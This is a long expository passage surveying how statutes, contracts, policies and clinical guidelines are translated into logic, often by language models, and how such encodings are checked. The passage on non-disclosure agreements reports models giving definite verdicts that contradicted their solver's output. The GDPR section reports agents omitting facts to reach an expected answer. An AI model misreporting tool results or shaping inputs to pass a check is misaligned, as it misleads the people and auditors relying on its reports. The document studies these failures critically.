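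It is also hard to tell in advance which laws are suitable for encoding. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which argues for executable law, counts tax, financial regulation and data protection as suitable and constitutional interpretation as unsuitable. By that classification, an Australian law on financial products should have been suitable, but Burdon and colleagues had trouble with it. The law requires firms to describe a target market for each product. The description must make it "reasonable to conclude" that buyers would likely be in that market and that the product would likely suit their needs. The Act's definition of "target market" refers to another provision, which relies on the ordinary meaning of the term.

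The team could copy these words into code, but the result did little to help a firm tell whether it complied. They turned to a guide in which the regulator asks for "objective, tangible parameters" that do not appear in the statute. The guide has no legal force, so a firm could pass a check based on it and still break the law. A single statute, and sometimes a single sentence, seems to contain both parts that can become code and parts that cannot.

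### Interpretation and the chance to object

Critics of encoding argue that it involves interpretation even when the rule looks precise. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) states that every encoding is an interpretation, and that there is often no authoritative version to compare it with. In some countries only courts can supply one, and only for provisions that matter in a dispute. *ICAIL 2021* argues instead that an interpretation everyone accepts is authoritative enough, since officials routinely enforce laws before any court has interpreted them. This standard works for the German month-end rule but not for "reasonable to conclude".

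Diver is more concerned about the people whom the encoded rules affect. Lawyers misread statutes too, but a program's interpretation is built into the form or the decision, where the person affected may not notice it or realize they can challenge it. Programmers also decide where a human can intervene, which Diver thinks gives them power that belongs to the courts. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, discusses a similar argument by the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, that code makes, interprets and applies a rule in one step. Sileno replies that designers can separate these steps again, and that they should assume any formalization may be wrong and build in ways for people to appeal its results and for courts to overrule them.

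How much this objection to an audit matters depends on how people use the verdict. If a lender's constraint only flags approvals for review, someone still has to read the rule. If it blocks loans automatically, or if the lender answers complaints by saying the decision passed the check, applicants have to argue against an interpretation they may never have seen. An appeal procedure would help them little unless the lender also disclosed the constraint.

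### Keeping vague terms open

Encoding several possible meanings of a vague term can partly address the problem. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code as an answer set program. Under the code, a thief who snatches an object commits snatch theft if the violence affects only the object, and robbery if it is against the person. Which offence applies can depend on how closely the object adhered to the victim's body, for which there is no objective measure. The program therefore uses a choice rule to make the solver produce a separate answer set for each level of adherence. The vagueness makes no difference in a case if every answer set contains the same offence, but if the offences differ, the judge can see that the verdict depends on the level of adherence.

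Evidence can reduce the number of answers. For example, if a photograph shows space between a handbag and the victim's waist, the user can add a rule that excludes the levels of attachment the photograph contradicts. The rule in the paper excludes levels below 2. But elsewhere the paper gives earrings, which are tightly attached, a level of 4, so the inequality may be reversed.

The program also flags conflicting rulings. A court in Bari held in 2022 that neck pain is only pain, whereas Italy's highest criminal court had classed it as an illness in 2008. The classification determines whether causing neck pain can count as the crime of personal injury. The Bari ruling is more recent, but the 2008 ruling comes from a higher court, so the program reports a contradiction and leaves the choice to the user.

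A simpler remedy is to have a person decide whether the vague term applies. The coders in the copyright experiment marked such terms with an asterisk and sometimes added a note that the user should consult case law. Witt and colleagues also suggest cautious names for conclusions, such as "potential copyright infringement". But the constraint then checks only what follows from the person's answer. Answering "yes" to "reasonable steps" may decide the whole case, so the auditor should ask for a record of who answered and why.

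Past decisions can answer some of these questions. The philosopher John Horty argues that precedents constrain later courts by ranking reasons. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out a precedent in Horty's model as a triple of facts, reason and outcome. The facts are factors that each favour one side, and the reason consists of factors that favour the outcome. Heydari and Leowald illustrate the idea with a court that bans a moped from the park because of its motor and dangerous speed, even though people ride it for recreation:

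({dangerous speed, recreational use}, {dangerous speed}, vehicle)

This decision ranks dangerous speed above recreational use. If a motorized scooter has the same two factors, a later court must call it a vehicle. A child's tricycle has only the recreational factor, so the court must not call it one. No court has yet weighed an ambulance's emergency function as a factor, so the court may decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

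The reason the court gives affects how far the precedent reaches. Suppose the moped was also noisy, and the court relied on both noise and speed. A quiet scooter would then fall outside the ruling, because noise was part of the court's reason.

Heydari and Leowald conclude that open texture shrinks as courts decide more cases. This is plausible as long as the decisions stand, but some are later overturned. A US appeals court treated a 1992 decision about a construction platform as settling that a dredge was not a "vessel", and the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court in 2005. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) adds conditions for such cases to the formal model. A precedent binds a court only if it comes from a court with authority over that court. It can also lose its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the court that set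 it disregarded a binding precedent. An encoded ranking therefore has to include the court, date and current status of every decision. Someone also has to judge whether a particular scooter's speed is dangerous, which can be as open a question as whether the scooter is a vehicle.

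## Using language models to translate law into logic

Encoding law by hand is slow and expensive. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) cites Direct File, the US tax agency's filing system, which cost $16 million and took more than two years to build. Autoformalization, in which a language model encodes the law, could cut that cost. But the model may misinterpret a provision and still produce code that runs, so nobody notices the mistake.

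### From a statute to code

Systems differ in their details, but most of the work falls into five steps:

1. Split the text into pieces small enough to translate one at a time. A tax form is already divided, so Han and colleagues turn each box on the form into one function.
2. Fix a vocabulary for all the pieces. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, needed close to 200 terms for Texas statutes. One term gives a vehicle's speed at a given time, so rules with different speed limits can share it.
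3. Translate each piece. The model receives the provision and the vocabulary, and returns code.
4. Repair the syntax. If the code is malformed, the model gets the error message and tries again.
5. Merge the pieces into one program, so that each rule can use definitions and results from the others.

The vocabulary serves the same purpose as the list of terms that the Australian copyright coders agreed on. If the vocabulary lacks a concept, the model has to approximate it, and the approximation may differ each time.

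Syntax repair helps some models more than others. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models write solver code for contract clauses and gave them three rounds to correct it. After those rounds, all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's code was usable, but 28.7 percent of the output from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was still unusable.

Splitting and merging cause errors that are harder to see. Amrollahi and colleagues translate each rule as if it were self-contained, so the translation misses any definition or exception in another section. After merging, one wrong piece can make many results wrong. In Han and colleagues' tests for the 2024 tax year, a program written by GPT-5.5 got 91 percent of boxes right but only 35 percent of whole returns, mainly because it got the refund line wrong.

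### Code that runs and is wrong

The lending rule forbids loans over the debt limit unless a guarantor has signed. One faulty translation might drop the exception and forbid loans to Ben and Cleo, who are both over the limit, even if a guarantor had signed for them. Another might misplace the "unless" and require the lender to approve anyone over the limit who has a guarantor.

| Translation | Ben approved, no guarantor | Cleo approved, guarantor | Cleo refused, guarantor |
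|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (approve and over) → guarantor | violation | satisfied | satisfied |
| Exception dropped: over → not approve | violation | violation | satisfied |
| "Unless" misplaced: (over and guarantor) → approve | satisfied | satisfied | violation |

All three versions run without errors, and none contradicts itself. The version that drops the exception wrongly flags Cleo's loan. Misplacing the "unless" is worse for an auditor, because Ben's unlawful loan passes. Test cases help only if they cover the exception. If the only test is Ben's loan, the version without the exception looks correct.

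Research on Catala, the language with built-in exceptions, shows that valid syntax proves little about whether a translation is correct. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, collected 591 provisions, mostly from French tax and benefits law, that lawyers and programmers had translated into Catala. They gave models the text of each provision and the declarations of the terms it uses, so the models did not have to choose the vocabulary. Without examples, GPT-4.1 wrote valid syntax for 2.2 percent of the 89 test provisions. One similar example raised this to 46.1 percent, and 16 examples raised it to 88.8 percent. The best models that the researchers trained on Catala reached 93.3 percent.

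"Valid" here means only that the code follows Catala's grammar. The other scores measure how closely the code resembles the human version, and the researchers did not test what it computes. Resemblance is a poor substitute for that test. One model lost points for writing "up to 30 April" where the human version had "before 1 May", which means the same thing. Another correctly copied an amount used to calculate housing benefit, €8,181, but applied it until the end of 2023 instead of the end of September, which would make the calculation wrong for three months. In other examples, the models' code contained dates that were not in the provision.

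One model also omitted a clause beginning "sauf" ("except"). That code was also malformed, so a syntax check would have rejected it, but not because of the missing clause. Heydari and Leowald cite the 88.8 percent figure as evidence that such translation is feasible, and they would check the result for type errors and violated constraints. Neither check would catch a wrong end date unless someone had written a constraint about it. Lorenzo and colleagues are more cautious. They claim only that the code may help the lawyers and programmers who write Catala together, not that anyone can use it as it is.

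### Translating there and back

Checking a translation is difficult when there is no correct version to compare it with. Amrollahi and colleagues propose a roundtrip in which a model formalizes a rule, translates the formula back into English, and then formalizes that English without seeing the original. An SMT solver then searches for a situation in which the two formulas differ. If there is none, they are equivalent and the rule passes.

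When the formulas differ, a model judges which of the three translations went wrong first. The system repairs that one, redoes the later ones and checks again, for up to three rounds. The researchers compared this method with starting over, using 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. The table shows the share of rules that passed.

| | No repair | Start over | Diagnose and repair |
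|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 did worse when it used diagnosis than when it started over, because it nearly always identified the first translation as the faulty one. It did this mainly because it was prompted to examine that translation first. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 90.7 percent for traffic and 94.7 percent for wildlife.

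A higher pass rate is useful only if rules that pass are more likely to be accurate. To test this, the researchers had a separate language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as having drifted if the two texts seemed unrelated or contradictory. After repair, 14 to 46 percent of failing rules had drifted, depending on the statute and model, compared with 9 to 24 percent of passing rules. Within each pairing of statute and model, failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing rules.

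One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formalizations without knowing which had passed. A detail was wrong in 1 of the 14 that passed and 3 of the 11 that failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms, in which the first formula was right and a later translation introduced the error. Exceptions often cause these false alarms. The back-translation restates an exception as a positive rule, and the second formalization then reverses its meaning, much like the misplaced "unless" above.

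### Why two translations can share an error

More basically, the roundtrip can miss a mistake in the first formalization. Suppose the first formalization of the lending rule drops the guarantor. The back-translation will then be something like "A lender must not approve a loan if debt exceeds 40 percent of income." The second formalization starts from that sentence, so it has no guarantor either, and the two formulas match. Accurate later translations make this worse because they preserve the mistake.

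Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Comparing several separate translations of the original text, as Amazon does in its policy checker, avoids it. But two translations can still contain the same misreading, especially if they come from the same model or use a vocabulary with no word for "guarantor".

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often such checks fail. They took correct logical translations of English sentences and made wrong ones by changing one thing, such as removing a negation or deleting a condition. They then gave both kinds to several checkers, including a language model that judged whether the sentence and the formula matched, and a roundtrip starting from the formula. The table shows the results on ProofWriter, an established set of logic puzzles, and LongFaithCheck, a new set of longer sentences.

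| Check | ProofWriter: correct accepted | ProofWriter: wrong accepted | LongFaithCheck: correct accepted | LongFaithCheck: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 80.1% | 2.2% | 98.8% | 50.1% |
| Majority of three judges | 99.4% | 38.9% | 99.9% | 73.2% |
| Roundtrip | 90.3% | 78.0% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On ProofWriter, the roundtrip accepted 78 percent of the wrong translations, as one would expect from a check that doesn't use the original sentence. It rejected almost all translations of the longer sentences, right or wrong. The judges, by contrast, accepted at least half of the wrong translations of long sentences. Taking a majority vote made them more lenient.

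These percentages probably don't carry over to current systems or to statutes, because the judges and roundtrips used small models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the sentences were artificial. A stronger model should reject fewer correct translations in a roundtrip, but it might also reproduce the wrong ones more reliably.

FOL-Proof, Clark and Katz's own checker, uses a hand-written grammar of English to list the possible readings of the original sentence, and converts each into logic by fixed rules. A solver, rather than a language model, then determines the verdict by testing whether the proposed formula is equivalent to any of the resulting formulas. If the program cannot complete the analysis, it abstains.

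Its perfect ProofWriter scores therefore apply only to sentences it can handle. In a separate test on correct ProofWriter translations, it abstained on 22 percent of them. When Clark and Katz restricted a reasoning program to certified translations, every answer it gave was correct, but it could answer only a quarter of the ProofWriter questions because one uncertified sentence blocked a whole problem. Statutes would be harder still, since long sentences can have thousands of possible analyses.

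The grammar may also allow a reading that the author did not mean. "Some applicants are not eligible" normally means that at least one applicant is ineligible. For sentences of this form, FOL-Proof accepted formulas that mean "no applicant is eligible".

### What the text leaves unsaid

Even an accurate translation can give a different answer from a lawyer's, because legal texts rely on unwritten assumptions. Wang and colleagues studied this with real non-disclosure agreements. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from a contract clause, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral).

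In one example, a clause lets the recipient use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement tested against it is that the recipient may not use the information for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. A solver returns "neutral" because the clause does not establish that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, although many readers would say that the statement follows.

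When the researchers relabelled 400 examples according to strict logic, 89 changed to "neutral", 71 from "follows" and 18 from "contradicts". Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the labels, and they disagreed mostly over whether a statement followed or was neutral.

The researchers then compared three ways of getting an answer from each model. The model judged the text directly, it translated the text into logic and gave its own verdict on the translation, or a solver checked the translation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the strict labels in 63.1 percent of cases when it judged the text, 83.0 percent when it judged the logic, and 74.5 percent when the solver decided. For all five models, the solver's verdicts were less accurate than the model's own verdicts on the logic, partly because some of the code was unusable.

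The solver and the models tended to make opposite mistakes. When Llama judged the text directly, it answered "follows" when the correct answer was "neutral" in 30.4 percent of all cases, and made the reverse mistake in 4.2 percent. With DeepSeek-V3.2's translations, the solver answered "neutral" when the correct answer was "follows" in 21.5 percent of cases, and made the reverse mistake in 1.1 percent. Models tend to fill in missing assumptions, while a solver uses only what the translation contains.

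The prompts in this study asked the models to write their assumptions into the logic, but the models sometimes invented assumptions. One clause required each party to return all materials on request, and the statement being tested was that the recipient could keep some of the information afterwards. The formalization added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause did not contain. A solver treats invented premises like real ones, so its verdict follows from the formalization but may not hold for the actual contract.

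Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" verdict, then asking a lawyer whether to accept them. They have not tested this, but it would at least give the lawyer a specific question. In the example above, the lawyer would only have to decide whether the purpose of the disclosure was one of those in the agreement.

The models' reports about the solver were also unreliable. The prompts instructed them to produce a verdict by running the solver, but they often gave a definite verdict when running the code returned "neutral". This happened in 15.3 percent of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6 percent when unusable code is excluded). An auditor should therefore run the solver separately and keep its output.

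### Legal errors in GDPR code

Some translations stay close to the words of a law and still get the law wrong. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, studied this problem with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. One AI agent drafted a short scenario with a yes-or-no question, a set of rules and a list of facts. Four others gave scores from 0 to 100, one each for the scenario, code format, logic and legal accuracy. The drafting agent revised its work until the average passed 70. This test is lenient, since a draft with zero for legal accuracy and full marks for everything else would pass with 75.

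The agents passed 400 samples. Six human annotators chose 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed their work. Because of this selection, the study cannot show how common errors are, but it shows what kinds the automated checks missed.

The formalizations worked best for rights with few conditions, such as the right to take one's data to a competing service. The code correctly determined that a fitness app's customer had this right, even though the company had refused the request.

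Other rules lost a distinction between people or purposes. In one scenario, an outside health provider examines a manufacturer's workers, and the GDPR lets the provider process their medical data for occupational health. The manufacturer's personnel department also wants the workers' anxiety scores and medication records, to plan staffing. The code treated both uses of the data as one activity, so the provider's exception covered the employer too, and the verdict was "lawful". The exception was correct, but the code had no way to limit it to the provider.

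In another case, the code gave customers a right to the data only after the company had completed a check of their identity. In law, customers have the right all along, though the company may need to check who is asking before it hands the data over.

The extracted facts could be wrong even when the rules were right. One question was whether a company could start pre-ticking the advertising consent box. The facts described the existing form, where users had to tick the box themselves, so the evaluation could easily approve a change that the GDPR forbids. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some agents left out facts to obtain the expected answer.

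Negation caused a different problem. To show that no exception applied, one set of rules required eight separate facts, such as "no vital interests basis" and "no public health basis". The answer was right because the list of facts happened to include all eight. If one had been missing, the code could not have concluded that no exception applied. The law assumes that an exception does not apply until someone establishes it, so these rules put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

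### Which check finds which error

| Error | Checks that can detect it | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bad syntax | Parser or compiler | Anything wrong with the meaning |
| Inconsistency | Solver run on the rules alone | Rules that are consistent but wrong |
| Infidelity to the text | Roundtrip, FOL-Proof, model judge, test cases | Shared errors, unintended readings, untested exceptions |
| Infidelity to the law | Legal review, records of real decisions | Questions the reviewer did not consider or the records do not cover |

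Checking translations against test cases with known answers currently gives the strongest results. Han and colleagues had models translate US tax forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, a language for programs and proofs. They ran each program on a few sample returns, and whenever a box had the wrong value, the model rewrote the function for that box. They tested the finished programs on separate returns that accountants had written. GPT-6's programs got every return right for 2024 and 2025. When GPT-6 calculated the 2025 returns directly, with web search but no program, it got 66 percent right.

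A translation that passes every test can still contain errors, because the test returns exercised only about 73 percent of the programs' branches. An untested branch could be missing an exception, the kind of error that Ben's loan fails to reveal. Han and colleagues also sampled 50 boxes from Claude Opus 5.5's translations and tried to prove that each matched the reference program on every input. They succeeded for 43. Opus 5.5 had made errors in six of the other seven. In the seventh, the reference program wrongly gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of $200,000.

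When no known answers exist, a tester can compare the software's results for similar people. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) does this for US tax software. For example, a blind taxpayer should not owe more than an otherwise identical sighted one, because US law gives blind people a larger standard deduction. This test would catch code that lowered the deduction for blindness instead of raising it. Code that left out the increase would still pass, since both taxpayers would owe the same.

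All of these tests depend on where the expected answers come from. Tax forms have less legal authority than the statute behind them, so a program that follows a form exactly will repeat any mistakes in it. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviews earlier encodings of law and finds that researchers compared them with the government's own code, a calculator, other encodings or a single official outcome. None used independent records of real outcomes across different versions of the law. The rule missing from OpenFisca's code for French family benefits shows the risk of using existing software as the reference, since an encoding with the same omission would have matched that code.

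## When rules conflict

An airline's refund policy begins with a broad rule: passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Further on, it lists exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, had Amazon's policy checker translate the policy into logic. The translation missed the link between the two passages and contained two unrelated rules:

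(flight operated and not travelled) → no refund

denied boarding → refund

Suppose the airline turns away a passenger, Finn, and his flight departs without him. The first rule denies him a refund and the second requires one, so the facts of his case and the two rules cannot all be true.

As with the contradictory loan rules in Cleo's case, a solver can therefore "prove" any claim about Finn, including that he owes the airline a million dollars. An audit that checks only whether the chatbot's answer follows from the policy will approve every answer, while one that checks whether the answer is consistent with the policy will reject them all, including the right one.

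Checking the rules on their own does not reveal the problem, because the two rules are satisfiable together as long as nobody is in Finn's position. Together they imply that nobody ever is, so a solver would certify as valid the claim that no airline turns passengers away from flights that operate. The auditor therefore has to repeat the consistency check with the facts of each case. Amazon's checker does this, and when the facts alone contradict the rules, it returns "Impossible" and lists the rules responsible.

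An auditor can also detect the problem by testing both a claim and its negation. If the solver refutes both, the premises are contradictory. Ganguly and colleagues trained a small language model to use a solver and found that, in at least one puzzle, it ran both tests without being prompted to, then confirmed the contradiction by testing the premises alone. An auditor who tests only the claim they hope to prove would miss this sign of contradiction.

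Adding "and not denied boarding" to the conditions of the first rule fixes the refund rules. Bayless and colleagues report that such missed exceptions repeatedly caused "Impossible" verdicts, and that revising the formalization of this one policy took several person-hours.

### Conflicts in the text itself

The airline's policy was consistent, and only the translation was wrong. In Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers the sale of a main home, the problem is in the law itself, so an accurate translation would preserve it. Couples who have to sell early, for example because of a new job, get a reduced exemption. The statute reduces one of two limits, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't specify which one applies when only one spouse falls short of the two-year requirement.

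Suppose the husband meets the requirement and the wife has lived in the house for only 12 of the required 24 months. On one reading, each spouse has a limit of $250,000 and the law halves only hers, so the couple can exclude $375,000. On the other, the law halves their joint limit of $500,000, so they can exclude $250,000. With a gain of $400,000, they would pay tax on either $25,000 or $150,000. Both readings give $500,000 when both spouses fully qualify, so test cases with only such couples would not reveal the conflict.

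Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, credit the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky with identifying this conflict. They encoded both readings in Prolog and had the program search for couples who would get different results. Their earlier version contained only the first reading, so it could not find any conflict. When a formalization passes a consistency check, an auditor should therefore consider that the translator may have silently chosen one reading and left no evidence of the other. The tax agency has settled this conflict with a regulation that adopts the first reading.

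Real conflicts can be much rarer than apparent ones. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) examined 405 rules from the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. They kept the rules in English and used a language model to look for conflicts within groups of related rules. When they simply asked for conflicts, the model reported 221, and human reviewers confirmed three. In most of the others, an exception or example elsewhere in the document resolved the apparent conflict, or a single response could satisfy both rules.

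The researchers then required three things for each report: a concrete situation in which both rules apply, an argument that no response satisfies both, and an argument that the surrounding text does not resolve the clash. This produced 13 reports, and the reviewers confirmed five. In one confirmed report, a user submits broken code, asks for explanatory comments, and wants only code in return. One rule forbids changes the user did not request, while another calls for code that runs.

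### Guidelines for patients with several diseases

Medical societies usually write guidelines for one disease at a time, but many patients have several. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, looked for conflicts in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, which are diabetes drugs that doctors also prescribe for heart failure and kidney disease. Their system works as follows:

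1. It extracts recommendations that specify a group of patients and a drug treatment, and puts similar ones together.
2. A language model matches the diseases, drugs and measurements to standard medical codes.
3. The model turns these into conditions that a computer can test, such as "has type 2 diabetes" or "eGFR below 45" (eGFR is a measure of kidney function).
4. It combines the conditions and the recommended action into an "if, then" rule.
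5. A solver compares the rules in pairs.

The last step treats each comparison as a satisfiability problem. For two rules with opposing actions, the solver checks whether a patient could meet both conditions, only the first, or only the second, and the results determine the type of conflict.

| Type | Relation between the conditions | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Identical | Continue or stop the SGLT2 inhibitor when eGFR is below 15 or the patient is on dialysis | 37 |
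| Implication | One contains the other | Metformin is "contraindicated" when eGFR is below 30, but "avoid" when it is below 45 | 115 |
| Local | They overlap, but neither contains the other | The SGLT2 inhibitor is recommended for diabetes with kidney disease, but contraindicated for symptomatic low blood pressure | 2,442 |

The paper's main finding is that 90.6 percent of conflicts are local, meaning they affect only patients with a particular combination of conditions, but the counts in its table give 94.1 percent.

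Some of these conflicts could result from translation errors. One of the researchers, who has expertise in medicine and data science, checked 565 rules and judged 80.1 percent of them correct. More than half of the errors involved lost context. For example, a rule translated from a section on treating type 2 diabetes might omit the condition that the patient has diabetes. The rule would then apply to everyone and overlap with many rules it shouldn't. At this error rate, if errors were spread evenly, about 36 percent of rule pairs would contain at least one wrong rule.

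However, the researchers corrected the errors before they counted the conflicts, so few of the 2,594 pairs should come from mistranslation if the one reviewer caught the mistakes. They also tested the system without corrections on 226 pairs with known answers, and about 17 percent of the conflicts it reported were false. This is weak evidence about local conflicts, because only 20 of the pairs were of that type. The system still did much better than language models working directly from the rules. It found 90 percent of the conflicts in the test, while GPT-5 found 19 percent.

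The definition of a conflict is a bigger problem than the translation. Doctors normally understand "recommended" to mean "recommended unless contraindicated". On that reading, the formalization in the blood pressure example left out an exception, as it did in the airline example. Xie and Du regard the blood pressure example as a real deadlock between protecting the kidneys and keeping blood pressure safe. That may be true for some patients, but the solver cannot identify them. The metformin example is not much of a conflict either, because a doctor can follow both rules by not prescribing the drug.

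The method is also likely to produce a high share of local conflicts. Two unrelated diseases can nearly always occur in the same patient, and neither implies the other, so almost any clash between their rules counts as local, however rare the combination is. Counting pairs inflates the total further. Fifty recommendations and 49 contraindications for the same drug alone would produce 2,450 pairs. Many of the 2,442 would probably fail the stricter test the Model Spec researchers used. The 37 intrinsic conflicts are better candidates for true contradictions, although Xie and Du suspect many reflect different guideline versions or readings of the evidence.

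### Targets that no model can meet

Rules can be consistent with one another and still be impossible to satisfy for a particular population. Suppose a regulator sets three targets for a tool that labels defendants as high-risk or low-risk. The tool must have the same value in two groups for each of these measures:

- positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labelled high-risk who go on to reoffend
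- false negative rate (FNR), the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk
- false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk

Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the tool correctly labels Np(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For every PPV correct high-risk labels there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels is Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the formula that Chouldechova (2016) published in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*:

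FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can differ only if p does, and they must differ if p does unless the tool makes no false positives. Here are two groups of 1,000 people with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 200 |
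| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 |

People who do not reoffend are three times as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B. Retraining the model cannot change this while PPV and FNR stay at these values.

The formula helps explain a dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts use. In data from a Florida county, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. The false positive rates were 45 and 23 percent, and the false negative rates were 28 and 48 percent. With these figures, the formula gives a PPV of about 62 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for White defendants. The news organization ProPublica criticized the gap in false positives, while the tool's developer replied that a given score meant the same risk in both groups, and both described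 the data correctly.

Setting a different threshold for each group can equalize the error rates, but only by giving up another target. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7 and 9.3 percent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent and also brings the two groups' false negative rates close together. Calculated from the base rate and error rates, the second group's positive predictive value falls to about 54 percent, compared with 73 percent in the first. The change also breaks the rule that people who differ only in group should get the same decision, because a score of 0.40 is now high-risk in the second group and low-risk in the first.

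Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a more general result. They consider three requirements for a risk score: the same distribution of scores in both groups, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. When base rates differ, no score can satisfy any two of these unless it predicts perfectly or carries no information about the outcome. For example, the first and third requirements conflict because if scores match actual risk in both groups, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30 percent risk, each group's average score must equal its base rate, and the distributions cannot be the same.

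They also prove that passing any finite list of such tests does not certify that a model is fair, because groups with different data can pass every test on the list and fail another. A model can still be approximately fair, and how close it can get depends on how well it predicts. In the example above, suppose the regulator allows the false positive rates to differ by five percentage points. With the FNR still at 0.2, the tool would need a PPV of at least 91 percent. Before anyone builds the model, an auditor can use a solver to check whether the base rates, targets and tolerances are compatible.

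### Ranking rules and writing exceptions

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts with three maxims: a specific rule prevails over a general one, a higher authority's rule over a lower authority's, and a later rule over an earlier one. The Model Spec uses the second maxim and assigns each section a level of authority, so Xie and colleagues looked for conflicts only between rules at the same level. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a solver-based legal system that chooses between applicable provisions by their authority, specificity and exceptions.

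All three maxims have limits. Specificity cannot settle a local conflict, since neither condition is contained in the other. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* notes that the later law prevails only if the two laws have identical scope. The maxims can also contradict one another, as they did in the Italian rulings on neck pain. *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* gives an American example, in which a lender holds a ship as security for a debt. Possession of the ship is enough to protect the lender's claim under the Uniform Commercial Code, but the federal Ship Mortgage Act requires the lender to file a statement. The code is newer and the act has higher authority, so the two maxims support opposite results, and the program draws no conclusion until someone ranks the maxims. The same problem can arise between federal and state lending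 law.

A more direct solution is to write the exception into the rules. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) does this for an article that permits processing sensitive personal data only under certain conditions. With the help of legal experts, the researchers added a ban that the article only implies and a rule that makes the permission override the ban.

*VEPA* (2026), a system of rules for controlling automated agents, rejects any rule set in which two rules with opposite decisions could apply to the same case. A solver searches for such a case before the rules take effect. This check would have caught the refund conflict before Finn reached the airport. It would also reject the medical guidelines until someone resolved every local conflict, including those between diseases that rarely occur together. Catala, by contrast, stops with an error only when a conflict arises in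 an actual case.

### Weights and who sets them

MaxSMT, an extension of SMT solving, can be used when constraints cannot all be satisfied. The user divides them into hard constraints, which must hold, and soft constraints, which the solver may break. Each soft constraint has a weight, and the solver minimizes the total weight of those it breaks.

Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, use this method to find what a company would have to change to comply with Taiwanese financial law. After checking that the law is consistent, they treat it as a set of hard constraints and the facts of the case as soft ones. In one case, an insurer's capital was 111 percent of its risk-based requirement. The encoded law requires an insurer with a ratio between 50 and 150 percent to submit and carry out an improvement plan, among other measures. This insurer had submitted a plan but not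 carried it out. With a weight of 1 for each fact, the solver returned a single change, which was to carry out the plan.

This answer depends on how the solver weights changes and treats missing facts. Raising the capital ratio to 200 percent would also avoid the penalty by changing one fact, so with equal weights, finding 80 percent more capital counts the same as carrying out an existing plan. The encoded law also requires two other measures, labelled "person removed" and "asset approved". The case file did not mention them, so the solver could assume that the insurer had taken both without counting either as a change. An insurer that followed the advice might therefore still be breaking the law.

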